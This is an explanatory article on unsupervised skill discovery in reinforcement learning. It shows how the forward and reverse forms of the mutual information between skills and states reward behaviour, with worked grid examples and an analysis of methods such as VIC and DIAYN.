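# Forward and reverse forms of the mutual information between skills and states, and what each rewards

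## What are the two ways of writing the mutual information between skills and states?

In unsupervised skill discovery, a reinforcement learning agent learns a range of distinct behaviours before anyone sets it a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number supplied by a designer to score each step, and trains the agent to collect as much of it as possible. Skill discovery begins with a phase of training that has no designer's reward and instead maximises the mutual information between a label the agent receives at the start of each attempt and the states it then visits. When this quantity is high, different labels lead to recognisably different states. Researchers hope that some of the resulting behaviours will give the agent a head start on later tasks.

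The idea comes from empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Earlier work measured empowerment as the mutual information between a sequence of actions and the final state, so the agent had to commit to its actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the fixed sequence with a policy that can react to what happens along the way, and several later methods extend it.

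### Skills and the states they reach

The setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In skill discovery, the policy also takes a label z as input and is written π(a|s,z), so the same trained network can behave quite differently for different labels.

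A skill is such a label, or the behaviour that the policy shows under it. Some authors call it an "option" or "context" instead. At the start of an episode, the agent draws z from a distribution p(z), the skill prior, and usually keeps the same z until the episode ends, as *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes. Some methods learn the prior together with the policy, and others fix it in advance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses a uniform prior when the skills are a numbered list and a standard normal distribution when z is a vector of real numbers.

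Each skill has a state distribution p(s|z), which records how often the agent is in each state while it runs that skill. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, define it for an episode without end:

p(s|z) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | z)

Here P(sₜ = s | z) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it runs skill z. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging p(s|z) over skills, weighted by the skill prior p(z), gives the average state distribution p(s) = Σ_z p(z) p(s|z).

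Suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells (left, middle and right) has two skills and picks each with probability 1/2. Under skill 1, it spends half its time in the left cell and half in the middle one. Under skill 2, it spends half its time in the middle cell and half in the right one. The average state distribution is then 1/4 for the left cell, 1/2 for the middle and 1/4 for the right.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

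Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a random quantity is. For the visited state S it is

H(S) = − Σ_s p(s) log p(s)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the corridor, H(S) = 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. H(S|Z) is the entropy of each skill's state distribution, averaged over the skill prior. Each skill in the corridor spends half its time in each of two cells, so H(S|Z) is 1 bit.

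The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The divergence from skill 1's state distribution to the average one is 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0.5 bits. Reversing the order makes it infinite, because the average distribution gives some probability to the right cell, which skill 1 never visits.

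Mutual information I(S;Z) is the amount by which knowing the skill reduces uncertainty about the state. Knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill by the same amount, as *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) notes. In the corridor, knowing the skill reduces uncertainty about the state from 1.5 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also write it as the average KL divergence from each skill's state distribution to the average state distribution. This also gives 0.5 bits in the corridor, since both skills' distributions are 0.5 bits from the average.

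Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the mutual information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the mutual information gives roughly the number of distinguishable outcomes. Gregor and colleagues use this conversion to interpret their results. One of their agents reached 6.0 nats, which corresponds to about 403 reachable states, in a grid world of 25 by 25 cells with four rooms joined by narrow doors. When states are continuous, integrals replace the sums and entropy can be negative, but mutual information cannot.

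### The forward form and the reverse form

Because mutual information is symmetric, it has two expansions into entropies:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)  (forward form)

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)  (reverse form)

The first term of the forward form, H(S), measures how widely and evenly the agent's states are spread when all its skills are pooled. The second term, H(S|Z), measures how spread out the states are within a single skill, averaged over skills. Subtracting it favours skills with predictable outcomes. The mutual information is therefore high when the skills together cover a wide range of states but each skill stays within a small part of that range.

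In the reverse form, H(Z) measures how varied the choice of skill is. It depends only on the skill prior, so it is constant when the prior is fixed. H(Z|S) measures how uncertain an observer is about the skill after seeing the state. Subtracting it favours skills that can be identified from the states they visit. In the corridor, H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who sees the agent in the left or right cell knows which skill is running, but one who sees it in the middle cell can only guess. The agent spends half its time in the middle cell, so H(Z|S) is 0.5 bits and the reverse form gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, the same as in the forward form.

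An example from Gregor and colleagues shows how the terms of the reverse form can change while its total still equals that of the forward form. An agent has three options, the first always ending in one state and the other two always ending in another. Gregor and colleagues argue that this agent really has only two options, and that it should choose the first half the time and either of the others the rest of the time. Suppose it chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The reverse form is then 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit and the forward form is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the agent drops the third option and chooses the first two equally often, the reverse form becomes 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The choice of option is half a bit less varied, but the final state also leaves half a bit less uncertainty about which option was chosen. Both terms of the forward form stay the same, because the agent still ends in each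 state half the time. Choosing uniformly among all three options would lower both forms to about 0.92 bits, because the agent would end in the second state two-thirds of the time.

### Where the names come from

"Forward" and "reverse" refer to the direction of a conditional probability. The conditional entropy in the forward form uses p(s|z), which follows the order of events because the agent picks a skill, acts, and then arrives in a state. The reverse form uses the skill posterior p(z|s), the probability that the agent was running skill z given that it is in state s. Bayes' rule converts p(s|z) into p(z|s).

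Gregor and colleagues first wrote the mutual information using the entropy of the final state, then rewrote it using the probability of the option given that state. They called the second version the "reverse expression" and preferred it because a model can learn to guess the option from the final state, whereas the first version contains the average distribution over final states, which is hard to obtain because it requires a sum over all options.

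Four years later, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, credited the terms to Gregor and colleagues and used them to classify existing methods of skill discovery. They placed seven under the reverse form and only one, Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), under the forward form, along with their own new method. By 2023, Park and colleagues treated "reverse-MI" and "forward-MI" approaches as established families and listed four methods in the forward family.

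These labels are unrelated to forward and reverse KL divergence. When a model q is fitted to a true distribution p, the forward KL divergence is D(p‖q) and the reverse is D(q‖p). The forward divergence is large when the model gives too little probability to something that does happen, and the reverse is large when the model gives probability to things that hardly ever happen. A method built on the reverse form of the mutual information need not minimise a reverse KL divergence. As Campos and colleagues describe them, both families of methods fit their models by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence.

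### What counts as a state

The S in I(S;Z) also varies from method to method. Four versions are common:

- The final state. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the method of Gregor and colleagues, compares skills by where they end, given where they started, so two routes to the same place count as one skill.
- Every visited state. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the DIAYN method, reward the agent at each step for being in a state that gives the skill away.
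- The next state, given the current one. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, the paper behind DADS, use I(S';Z|S), so that a skill counts by the change it makes from wherever the agent happens to be.
- The whole trajectory. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, use the sequence of states, because they want to encourage skills such as moving in a circle instead of skills such as going to a certain spot.

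*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses τ for any function of the visited states, and its method, Contrastive Intrinsic Control, uses the pair of a state and its successor. The mutual information can also use only part of the state, such as a robot's centre of mass, which steers the search towards skills that move the body around.

The mutual information can depend heavily on what S stands for. For example, two equally likely skills might each walk one full lap of a four-cell ring, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Both visit every cell equally often and finish where they began, so the mutual information is zero if S is any visited state or the final state. It is 1 bit, the maximum for two skills, if S is the whole trajectory or the next state given the current one. The forward and reverse forms give the same values as long as S means the same thing in both. Comparing a forward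 method with a reverse method that defines S differently therefore cannot isolate the effect of the form.

### Equal expressions with different reputations

Although the two forms are equal, many researchers treat the choice between them as a choice about exploration, meaning whether the agent seeks out states it does not yet know. Laskin and colleagues argue that the reverse form ensures variety in the skill labels but not in what the agent does, because a high H(Z) does not imply a high state entropy. They credit the forward form, which contains state entropy as a separate term, with ensuring diverse behaviour. *ComSD* (2023) cites earlier findings that reverse-form methods have trouble guaranteeing exploration in robots without some extra signal. More recently, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a group of methods that focus on the forward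 form to optimise state entropy explicitly and so improve exploration.

Other statements in the same literature are hard to reconcile with this. Laskin and colleagues themselves acknowledge that maximising the reverse form also implicitly maximises state entropy if the skill space is large enough. Sharma and colleagues, whose method uses the forward form, describe VIC and DIAYN as applications of the same principle, with skills that maximally cover the state space. Park and colleagues agree that the forward form explicitly maximises state entropy and that this helps in practice, but they add that maximising mutual information need not lead an agent to cover a larger region. Campos and colleagues calculated the rewards for a small grid world with two skills, assuming every probability was known exactly, and found that the two forms gave the same reward in every cell.

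The two forms are equal for every policy and every skill prior, so any change in behaviour that raises one raises the other by the same amount. If methods built on the two forms explore differently, the difference cannot come from the value of I(S;Z) itself.

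## If the two forms are equal, can they reward different things?

With exact probabilities, the forward and reverse forms give the same reward in every state that the skills visit. This doesn't follow just from the two forms being equal expressions for the mutual information, because an agent learns from the reward in each state it visits, and two sums can be equal even if their terms differ.

### The log-ratio identity

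Each form is an average over the pairs of skill and state that occur when the agent runs its skills. The reverse form averages log p(z|s) − log p(z), and the forward form averages log p(s|z) − log p(s). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(z|s) = p(s|z) p(z) / p(s)

Dividing both sides by p(z) and taking logarithms gives

log [p(z|s)/p(z)] = log [p(s|z)/p(s)]

This quantity is the log-ratio reward. The left side measures how much more probable skill z becomes once an observer sees state s. The right side measures how much more often skill z visits s than the skills do on average. The reward is positive in states that a skill visits more often than average, zero where it matches the average, and negative where it visits less often.

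In the three-cell corridor, both forms give skill 1 the same reward in each cell it visits. In the left cell, the reverse form gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit and the forward form gives log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. In the middle cell, both give zero. Skill 1 divides its time equally between the two cells, so its average reward is 0.5 bits, the mutual information found earlier.

The same changes in behaviour also increase both forms. Suppose skill z shifts a small share ε of its time from one state s to another state s′ that it already visits. Differentiating either form shows that the mutual information changes by about ε p(z) [r(s′,z) − r(s,z)], where r is the log-ratio reward. An agent that moves towards states with a higher log-ratio reward therefore increases the exact mutual information under either form.

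This identity explains why Campos and colleagues found the same rewards under both forms in their two-skill grid world. Each skill there earns the most in cells that only it visits.

The reward is zero in cells that neither skill has visited, but this does not follow from Bayes' rule, because p(s|z) and p(s) are both zero there and their ratio is undefined. Campos and colleagues get zero by adopting a convention for each form. For the reverse form, they assume that all skills are equally probable in an unseen state. For the forward form, they add the same vanishingly small number to every skill's probability of being there. Once exactly one skill has entered the cell, that skill can be inferred from the cell with certainty, and the exact reward there rises to its maximum.

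### Four skills on a grid of 16 cells

A larger example shows what this shared reward favours. An agent lives on a grid of four by four cells and has four skills, each with probability 1/4. Three arrangements are worth comparing, leaving aside for now how the agent gets to the cells:

- (A) Each skill stays in a single cell of its own.
- (B) Each skill spreads its time evenly over its own quadrant of four cells.
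- (C) Every skill spreads its time evenly over the whole grid.

In A, the agent is equally likely to be in any of four cells, so H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The skill determines the cell, so H(S|Z) is zero. In B, all 16 cells are equally likely, so H(S) is 4 bits. Given the skill, four cells are equally likely, so H(S|Z) is 2 bits. In C, H(S) is again 4 bits, and so is H(S|Z), because the cell is independent of the skill.

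In the reverse form, H(Z) is 2 bits in A, B and C. An observer who sees the agent's cell knows the skill for certain in A and B, but learns nothing about it in C.

| Arrangement | Cells visited | State entropy | State entropy given the skill | Skill entropy | Skill entropy given the state | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one cell each | 4 | 4 equally likely cells: 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
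| B: one quadrant each | 16 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| C: whole grid each | 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

B covers four times as many cells as A but has the same mutual information, because the net reward in each visited cell is the same. In the forward form, the term −log p(s) acts as a bonus for rarely visited states. It is 2 bits in each visited cell in A and 4 bits in B, where the agent divides its time among more cells. The other term, log p(s|z), is zero in A and −2 bits in B, because each skill in B spends only a quarter of its time in any one cell. The net reward is 2 bits in both. In the reverse form, log p(z|s) is zero and −log p(z) is 2 bits in both arrangements, so the reward is again 2 bits. In C, the reward is zero in every cell under either form.

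State entropy therefore counts only after subtracting the entropy within each skill. When a skill expands into cells that no other skill uses, both entropies rise by the same amount and the mutual information does not change. It would still be 2 bits even if the territories were unequal, with three of the skills keeping to one cell each and the fourth spreading over the remaining 13.

Overlap between skills does lower the mutual information. Suppose two of the skills both roam the left half of the grid and the other two both roam the right half. The agent still covers all 16 cells evenly, as in B and C, but H(S|Z) is 3 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit, because the observer can narrow the skill down to two. Even coverage of the grid can therefore give 2 bits, 1 bit or none, depending on how the skills divide the cells.

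Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, use a similar pair of cases to argue against mutual information as a measure of exploration. Four skills in a grid maze cover either one cell each or two cells each, and the mutual information is log 4 in both cases. They call the objective ambiguous because it scores both cases equally, although the skills explore more in the second. Their own method adds an explicit preference for states the skills have seldom visited.

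### The ceiling set by the number of skills

The 2 bits in A and B are the most that four skills can achieve. H(Z|S) cannot be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed H(Z), and the entropy of N skills is at most log N. Equally likely skills reach this maximum exactly when no two of them share a state. With a uniform prior, the log-ratio reward in each state is also at most log N, because p(z|s) is at most 1.

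Gregor and colleagues encountered this limit in an experiment where an agent had 30 equally likely options on a noisy grid. The agent's reward approached log 30, about 3.4 nats or 4.9 bits, when a model could confidently infer the option from the final state. A larger grid would not have raised the maximum. The 6.0 nats they report for another agent would require more than 400 labels if each label counted as one option.

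The ceiling also weakens the argument that the forward form secures varied behaviour because it contains state entropy. Laskin and colleagues, who make this argument, give a counterexample in an appendix. Their agent has four skills on a 10 by 10 grid. It can maximise the reverse form by sending each skill to a different neighbouring cell, which leaves 96 cells unexplored. Under the forward form, they expect the agent to visit a wider range of cells at first, but they conclude that its skills can end up in the same four cells. Both forms are then at their ceiling of 2 bits, so neither rewards further exploration.

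Elsewhere in the paper, Laskin and colleagues blame the poor results of earlier methods on how they estimate mutual information, not on the objective itself. Their grid example suggests that the objective is part of the problem when there are few skills, because even a perfect estimator would give the maximum score to skills that reach only four neighbouring cells.

### When the exact objective forces coverage

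Adding skills removes this freedom. With 16 skills on the 16-cell grid, the ceiling is 4 bits. H(S) is also at most 4 bits, since there are only 16 cells, so the agent can reach the ceiling only if H(S) is 4 bits and H(S|Z) is zero. Each skill must then keep to a single cell that no other skill uses.

At the ceiling, state entropy can lie anywhere between log₂ N and 4 bits when there are fewer than 16 skills. The range is 2 to 4 bits for four skills and 3 to 4 for eight, while with 16 skills the entropy must be 4 bits. Laskin and colleagues remark that a sufficiently large skill space maximises state entropy implicitly. In this grid, "sufficiently large" means at least as many skills as cells.

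With 32 equally likely skills, the maximum stays at 4 bits. The agent can reach it by assigning two skills to each cell. H(Z) is then 5 bits and H(Z|S) is 1 bit. Very large skill spaces also have a drawback, according to Laskin and colleagues. In their 100-cell grid, an agent with 100 skills could map each skill to its own cell and so memorise the environment. They add that existing methods use too few skills for this to have happened in practice.

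The calculation assumes that a skill can spend all its time in one cell. This is impossible if every episode starts in the same corner and S is any visited state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the starting cell makes up at least a tenth of every skill's state distribution. All 16 skills then share a state, so the mutual information must be below 4 bits. The highest achievable value depends on which state distributions the environment allows, and an even spread over cells may no longer be optimal.

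### When mutual information equals final-state entropy

Travel stops mattering when S is only the final state. If each skill always ends in one definite state, H(S|Z) is zero and the forward form reduces to

I(S;Z) = H(S)

Among skills of this kind, maximising the mutual information is the same as maximising the entropy of final states, which favours ending in as many different states as possible, each equally often. The reverse form contains no state-entropy term, but it has the same value and so favours the same outcome.

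Research on empowerment reached this result before skill discovery was a field. According to the introductory text *Empowerment* (2013), in a world with finitely many states and no randomness, the maximum equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The agent achieves this maximum by choosing actions in any way that makes those states equally likely.

Choosing actions uniformly usually does not maximize the mutual information. For example, an agent might take two steps, each up or down. Two of its four action sequences, up-down and down-up, return it to its starting point. If it chooses among the four uniformly, it ends where it started half the time and at each extreme a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. To reach the maximum of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, it must choose each of the two returning sequences with probability 1/6 and each of the others with probability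 1/3. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the optimal distribution over action sequences as an efficient exploration policy because it compensates for many paths leading to some states and few to others.

An agent with a fixed uniform skill prior cannot adjust its labels' probabilities in this way, but it can assign more labels to one outcome than to another. With six equally likely labels, the two-step agent could assign two to each of the three end points. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for skills that form a continuous range. A uniform prior is then no restriction, because the policy can reproduce any other prior by relabelling its skills. With few discrete labels, the match may be imperfect, as with three labels and two end points.

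The condition H(S|Z) = 0 fails when the environment is random. Suppose one action always takes the agent to state 1, while another takes it to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. To end in all three states equally often, the agent must choose the second action two-thirds of the time. State entropy is then 1.58 bits and the conditional entropy given the action is 0.67 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Choosing the two actions equally often lowers state entropy to 1.5 bits and conditional entropy to 0.5 bits, which raises the mutual information to 1 bit. The exact objective is therefore higher here when coverage is less even but outcomes are more predictable.

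Gregor and colleagues also proposed a version of VIC that satisfies the condition by definition. Its option is the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the episode. A trajectory contains its final state, so H(S|Z) is always zero. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, argues that this makes learning easier and faster, because the agent only has to increase the entropy of its final states, whereas an agent with explicit labels must also learn to make each label's outcome predictable. The number of labels also no longer limits the result.

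However, an agent does not fully choose its trajectory in a random environment. If a coin toss moves the agent left or right regardless of its action, the trajectory and the final state share 1 bit of information, although the agent controls nothing. Kwon shows that the original reward for this version of VIC omits the information that comes from random transitions and can therefore lead to poor solutions. In the coin-toss example, it omits the entire bit. Restoring the omitted information gives the correct mutual information, but this quantity measures the environment's randomness as well as the agent's control.

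The choice of S matters again for methods that look at more than the final state. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) lists the state at a random moment of the episode as one successful choice, with earlier moments more likely than later ones. Even a perfectly repeatable skill then has some conditional entropy unless it stays in one place, because an observer who knows the skill does not know the moment. A skill that is equally likely to be in any of four cells at that moment has 2 bits of conditional entropy. Mutual information then no longer equals state entropy, and moving around earns no credit in itself.

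### Where practice departs from the identity

The two forms give equal rewards when each uses both of its terms, with true probabilities and equal weights. Practical methods break these conditions by holding a term constant, replacing true probabilities with models, or weighting the terms unequally.

If the skill prior is fixed, leaving −log p(z) out of the reverse form's reward subtracts the same amount from every step, so in episodes of equal length it doesn't change which behaviours the reward favours. Leaving −log p(s) out of the forward form can change this, because H(S) depends on the policy. A reward of log p(s|z) alone averages 0 bits in arrangement A, −2 in B and −4 in C, so it ranks A above B. It would also give 0 bits to four skills that all stayed in the same cell. Campos and colleagues use a reward of this type in their method, but they first choose a distribution over states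 and fit a model of each skill's states to it. The model stays fixed while the policy learns, so the coverage comes from the distribution they chose beforehand.

The agent does not know any of the state-dependent probabilities in advance, so it uses models to approximate them. Reverse-form methods usually train a discriminator to approximate p(z|s), while forward-form methods model p(s|z) and p(s). Bayes' rule links the true probabilities, but separately trained models need not satisfy it. If a discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of only 1/2 in arrangement B, the reverse-form reward would be 1 bit, while the forward-form reward would still be 2 bits with an accurate model of the states.

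Changing the weights of the terms affects the two forms differently, even when every probability is exact. With a fixed prior, giving H(Z) more weight only adds a constant, so the reverse form ranks behaviours as before. Giving H(S) more weight creates a new objective. *COLLIE* (2026) lists an added entropy term among recent remedies for skill discovery, along with removing a term of the mutual information that works against exploration. If the weight on H(S) doubles, the forward form scores 4 bits in arrangement A, 6 in B and 4 in C. The agent now has a reason to prefer the whole quadrants of B to the single cells of A, but the four indistinguishable skills of C, which roam the entire grid, score as well as the four distinct skills of A.

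## What does the reverse form reward when a classifier estimates it?

When a classifier approximates the skill posterior, the reverse form rewards an agent for reaching states from which the classifier can identify the skill being run. The reward doesn't depend on how many such states there are. DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, meant to spread the skills out. VIC applies the reward only to the state in which a skill ends.

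### The variational lower bound

The classifier, called a discriminator, takes a state and outputs a probability q(z|s) for each skill, which replaces the unknown posterior p(z|s). To see what this substitution costs, write the reverse form as H(Z) plus the average of log p(z|s), and split the logarithm:

log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + log [p(z|s)/q(z|s)]

Within a single state, the last term averages to the KL divergence from the true posterior to the discriminator's output. Averaging over all the skills and states that occur, written E, gives

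I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[D(p(·|s)‖q(·|s))]

The divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a variational lower bound:

I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

The two sides are equal only if the discriminator matches the posterior in every state that the skills visit.

In the three-cell corridor, the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. An untrained discriminator that outputs 1/2 for both skills everywhere gives an estimate of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it learns to give the correct skill a probability of 0.9 in the two end cells, the estimate rises to about 0.42 bits even though the skills have not changed, and it reaches 0.5 when that probability reaches 1. The inequality holds for averages over all the states the skills visit, so an estimate from a small batch of states that the discriminator has memorised can exceed the true value.

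Training the discriminator raises the bound by shrinking the divergence. Training the policy can raise it by making the skills more distinct or by steering them towards states where the discriminator is already accurate. The exact reward contains only the incentive to make the skills more distinct.

### The training loop

The bound turns into a reward for each state:

r(s,z) = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

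DIAYN uses it in a loop:

1. Draw a skill z from the prior and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the policy π(a|s,z) and record the states it visits.
3. Give the agent the reward r(s,z) at every step.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eysenbach and colleagues use soft actor-critic, which also rewards random actions.
5. Update the discriminator on the recorded states, so that it gives a higher probability to the skill that was running.

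At first the skills behave almost identically, so the discriminator can do little better than chance. They start to separate because of accidental differences. Suppose two equally likely skills both pass through a cell, and 60% of the visits come from skill 1. Once the discriminator has learned these proportions, skill 1 receives log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits in that cell and skill 2 receives log₂(0.4/0.5) = −0.32 bits. These rewards push skill 1 toward the cell and skill 2 away from it, which makes the next round of classification easier.

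Eysenbach and colleagues call this a cooperative game because the policy and the discriminator both raise the same bound. They contrast it with adversarial methods, in which one network gains at the expense of another and training is often unstable. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes the DIAYN reward in the same terms. But training can still be hard to start. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the skills need the discriminator's output to diverge, but the discriminator can't learn to separate the skills until they have diverged.

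The term −log p(z) is constant under a uniform prior, but it matters when the agent can end an episode early, for example by falling over. Without it, the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. With it, the reward is zero when the discriminator is at chance and positive when the discriminator does better than chance. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest leaving the term out when finishing quickly is desirable, as when a car must reach the top of a hill.

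### What the reward leaves to optimise

With a fixed prior, only E[log q(z|s)] can improve. The agent is therefore rewarded only for making the skill identifiable from the state, and it has less left to gain as the discriminator becomes confident. With four equally likely skills, raising the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/2 adds 1 bit, and raising it from 1/2 to 0.99 adds almost another. Going from 0.99 to 1 adds only about 0.015 bits. The objective is then at its maximum, log N, and the agent has nothing more to gain, however small the region its skills occupy.

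Skills can earn reward for very small differences in state if the classifier can detect them. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* gives the example of a robot arm that lifts its hand 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another. The paper adds noise to the classifier's input so that only larger differences remain detectable.

According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), many skills can also end up crowded into a small part of the state space, because overfitting the discriminator to a small area is easier than getting a policy to reach a new one.

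### DIAYN's extra term

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that distinguishable skills need not be very different, and they built their objective to push the skills further apart. It has three parts:

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The first part rewards skills for determining which states the agent visits. The second rewards varied actions when all the skills are pooled. The third penalises skills that an observer could tell apart only by their actions. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this penalty with the example of a robot arm gripping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing.

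The information between action and skill in a given state is I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z). Substituting this and the reverse form gives

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S) − [H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)] = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The pooled action entropy H(A|S) cancels, leaving the mutual information plus the entropy of each skill's own actions. In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues multiply this second term by a weight α of 0.1. The expression has no state entropy term, so it can encourage coverage only indirectly, through the actions.

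Their argument for such a push is that acting at random makes the agent drift. If another skill visits nearby states, the agent will drift into states where the discriminator confuses the two skills. A skill can therefore be both random and recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other skills visit.

### Testing the argument on 16 cells

The four-by-four grid allows an exact check. Suppose the agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into the outer wall. Suppose also that episodes are long enough that the time spent reaching each territory doesn't matter. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same assumptions in their analysis. A skill that occupies a single cell has a choice of actions only in a corner of the grid, where two different actions leave it in place. In arrangement B, all four actions keep the agent inside its quadrant when it is in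 the corner of the grid, but only two do when it is in the cell nearest the centre. An even spread over the quadrant allows an average action entropy of 1.5 bits.

| Arrangement | Mutual information | Action entropy given state and skill | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one corner each | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2.1 bits |
| B: one quadrant each | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 2.15 bits |
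| C: whole grid each | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.2 bits |

The argument holds in this example. A and B have the same mutual information, but the action term favours B, and C scores below B because its skills are indistinguishable. However, with α = 0.1, B scores only 0.05 bits higher than A. Eysenbach and colleagues chose that weight for simulated robots, so this difference is only a rough guide to the effect's strength in their experiments.

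The action-entropy term's incentive to spread out also weakens quickly as territories grow. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, four skills could each stay inside a block of five by five cells in their own corner, covering 1% of the grid in total. A skill confined to such a block can reach 1.94 of the 2 bits of action entropy, so with α = 0.1 the score is 0.006 bits below the highest conceivable one.

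Even inside a quadrant, the action term doesn't favour uniform coverage. To reach the highest action entropy available there, 1.69 bits, a skill must spend about 52% of its time in the corner cell and only 8% in the cell nearest the centre, where it has to avoid two of its four actions. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in trained agents. DIAYN covered grid worlds unevenly and often concentrated on corners or other regions with easily distinguishable states. The paper attributes this to DIAYN's objective, which doesn't explicitly maximise state entropy. Avoiding the borders between skills may also contribute.

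Eysenbach and colleagues analysed two skills that split an N by N grid into equal halves. Their proof shows only that this even split is one optimum when the action term is left out, although they describe it as the unique optimum. Without that term, any two skills that never share a cell score just as well. They calculate that, with the action term, the even split comes within log(4)/(2N) of the best possible value, a gap of at most 0.01 bits for N = 100. They also conclude that shorter borders between territories score higher, so skills tend to divide the grid at bottlenecks such as doorways. These results don't rule out much smaller territories that score nearly as well.

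The argument fails altogether where actions have no effect. Suppose four neighbouring cells are traps that the agent cannot leave. Each skill can enter its own trap and then act completely at random, which gives 2 bits of mutual information and 2 bits of action entropy in the long run. Both terms are then at their maximum, even though the skills occupy only four adjacent cells.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a related result about what the agent learns. In the paper's five-state environment, one choice of first action reveals a hidden bit that determines how the environment works, and the other choices reveal nothing about it. Every set of skills that maximises the DIAYN objective takes the revealing action with probability at most 1/2. The proof uses exact probabilities, so a better discriminator would not raise this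 limit.

### What DIAYN's experiments found

The most direct test of the action term used a point that moves around a two-dimensional box. With a small α, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. With a larger α, they visited a more varied set of states, but an even larger α made them hard to tell apart. This agrees with the argument about random actions, although Eysenbach and colleagues plot the paths without reporting numbers for coverage.

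In another experiment, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills had to share the hallway, where rewards were low, but they learned to leave it and separate in the room. The reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so a low reward at the start doesn't necessarily stop a skill from reaching a region with higher reward later.

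The best-known results come from simulated robots. Without any task reward, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds and to do flips. Some skills kept a one-legged hopper upright for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping task, where algorithms trained on that task score between 1,000 and 3,000. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many kinds of curve, but no skill moved it in a straight line. The discriminator can identify a skill as easily from a curved path as from a straight one, so the reward did not favour the straight line that the usual task requires.

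Eysenbach and colleagues also ran 600 imitation tasks. In each, they took a path from a separate training run of DIAYN and used the discriminator to pick the skill most likely to have produced it. The full method, with 50 skills, followed these paths most closely. A version with a lower weight on action entropy did slightly worse, and one with five skills did worse still. Because the paths came from DIAYN itself, the test measures how well one run covers the behaviours found by another. A region that every run misses would not affect the score.

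### Fixed and learned skill priors

If the prior is free to change, H(Z) is no longer constant and the agent can favour some skills over others. For a given policy and discriminator, Eysenbach and colleagues derive the best prior as

p(z) ∝ exp(E[log q(z|s)])

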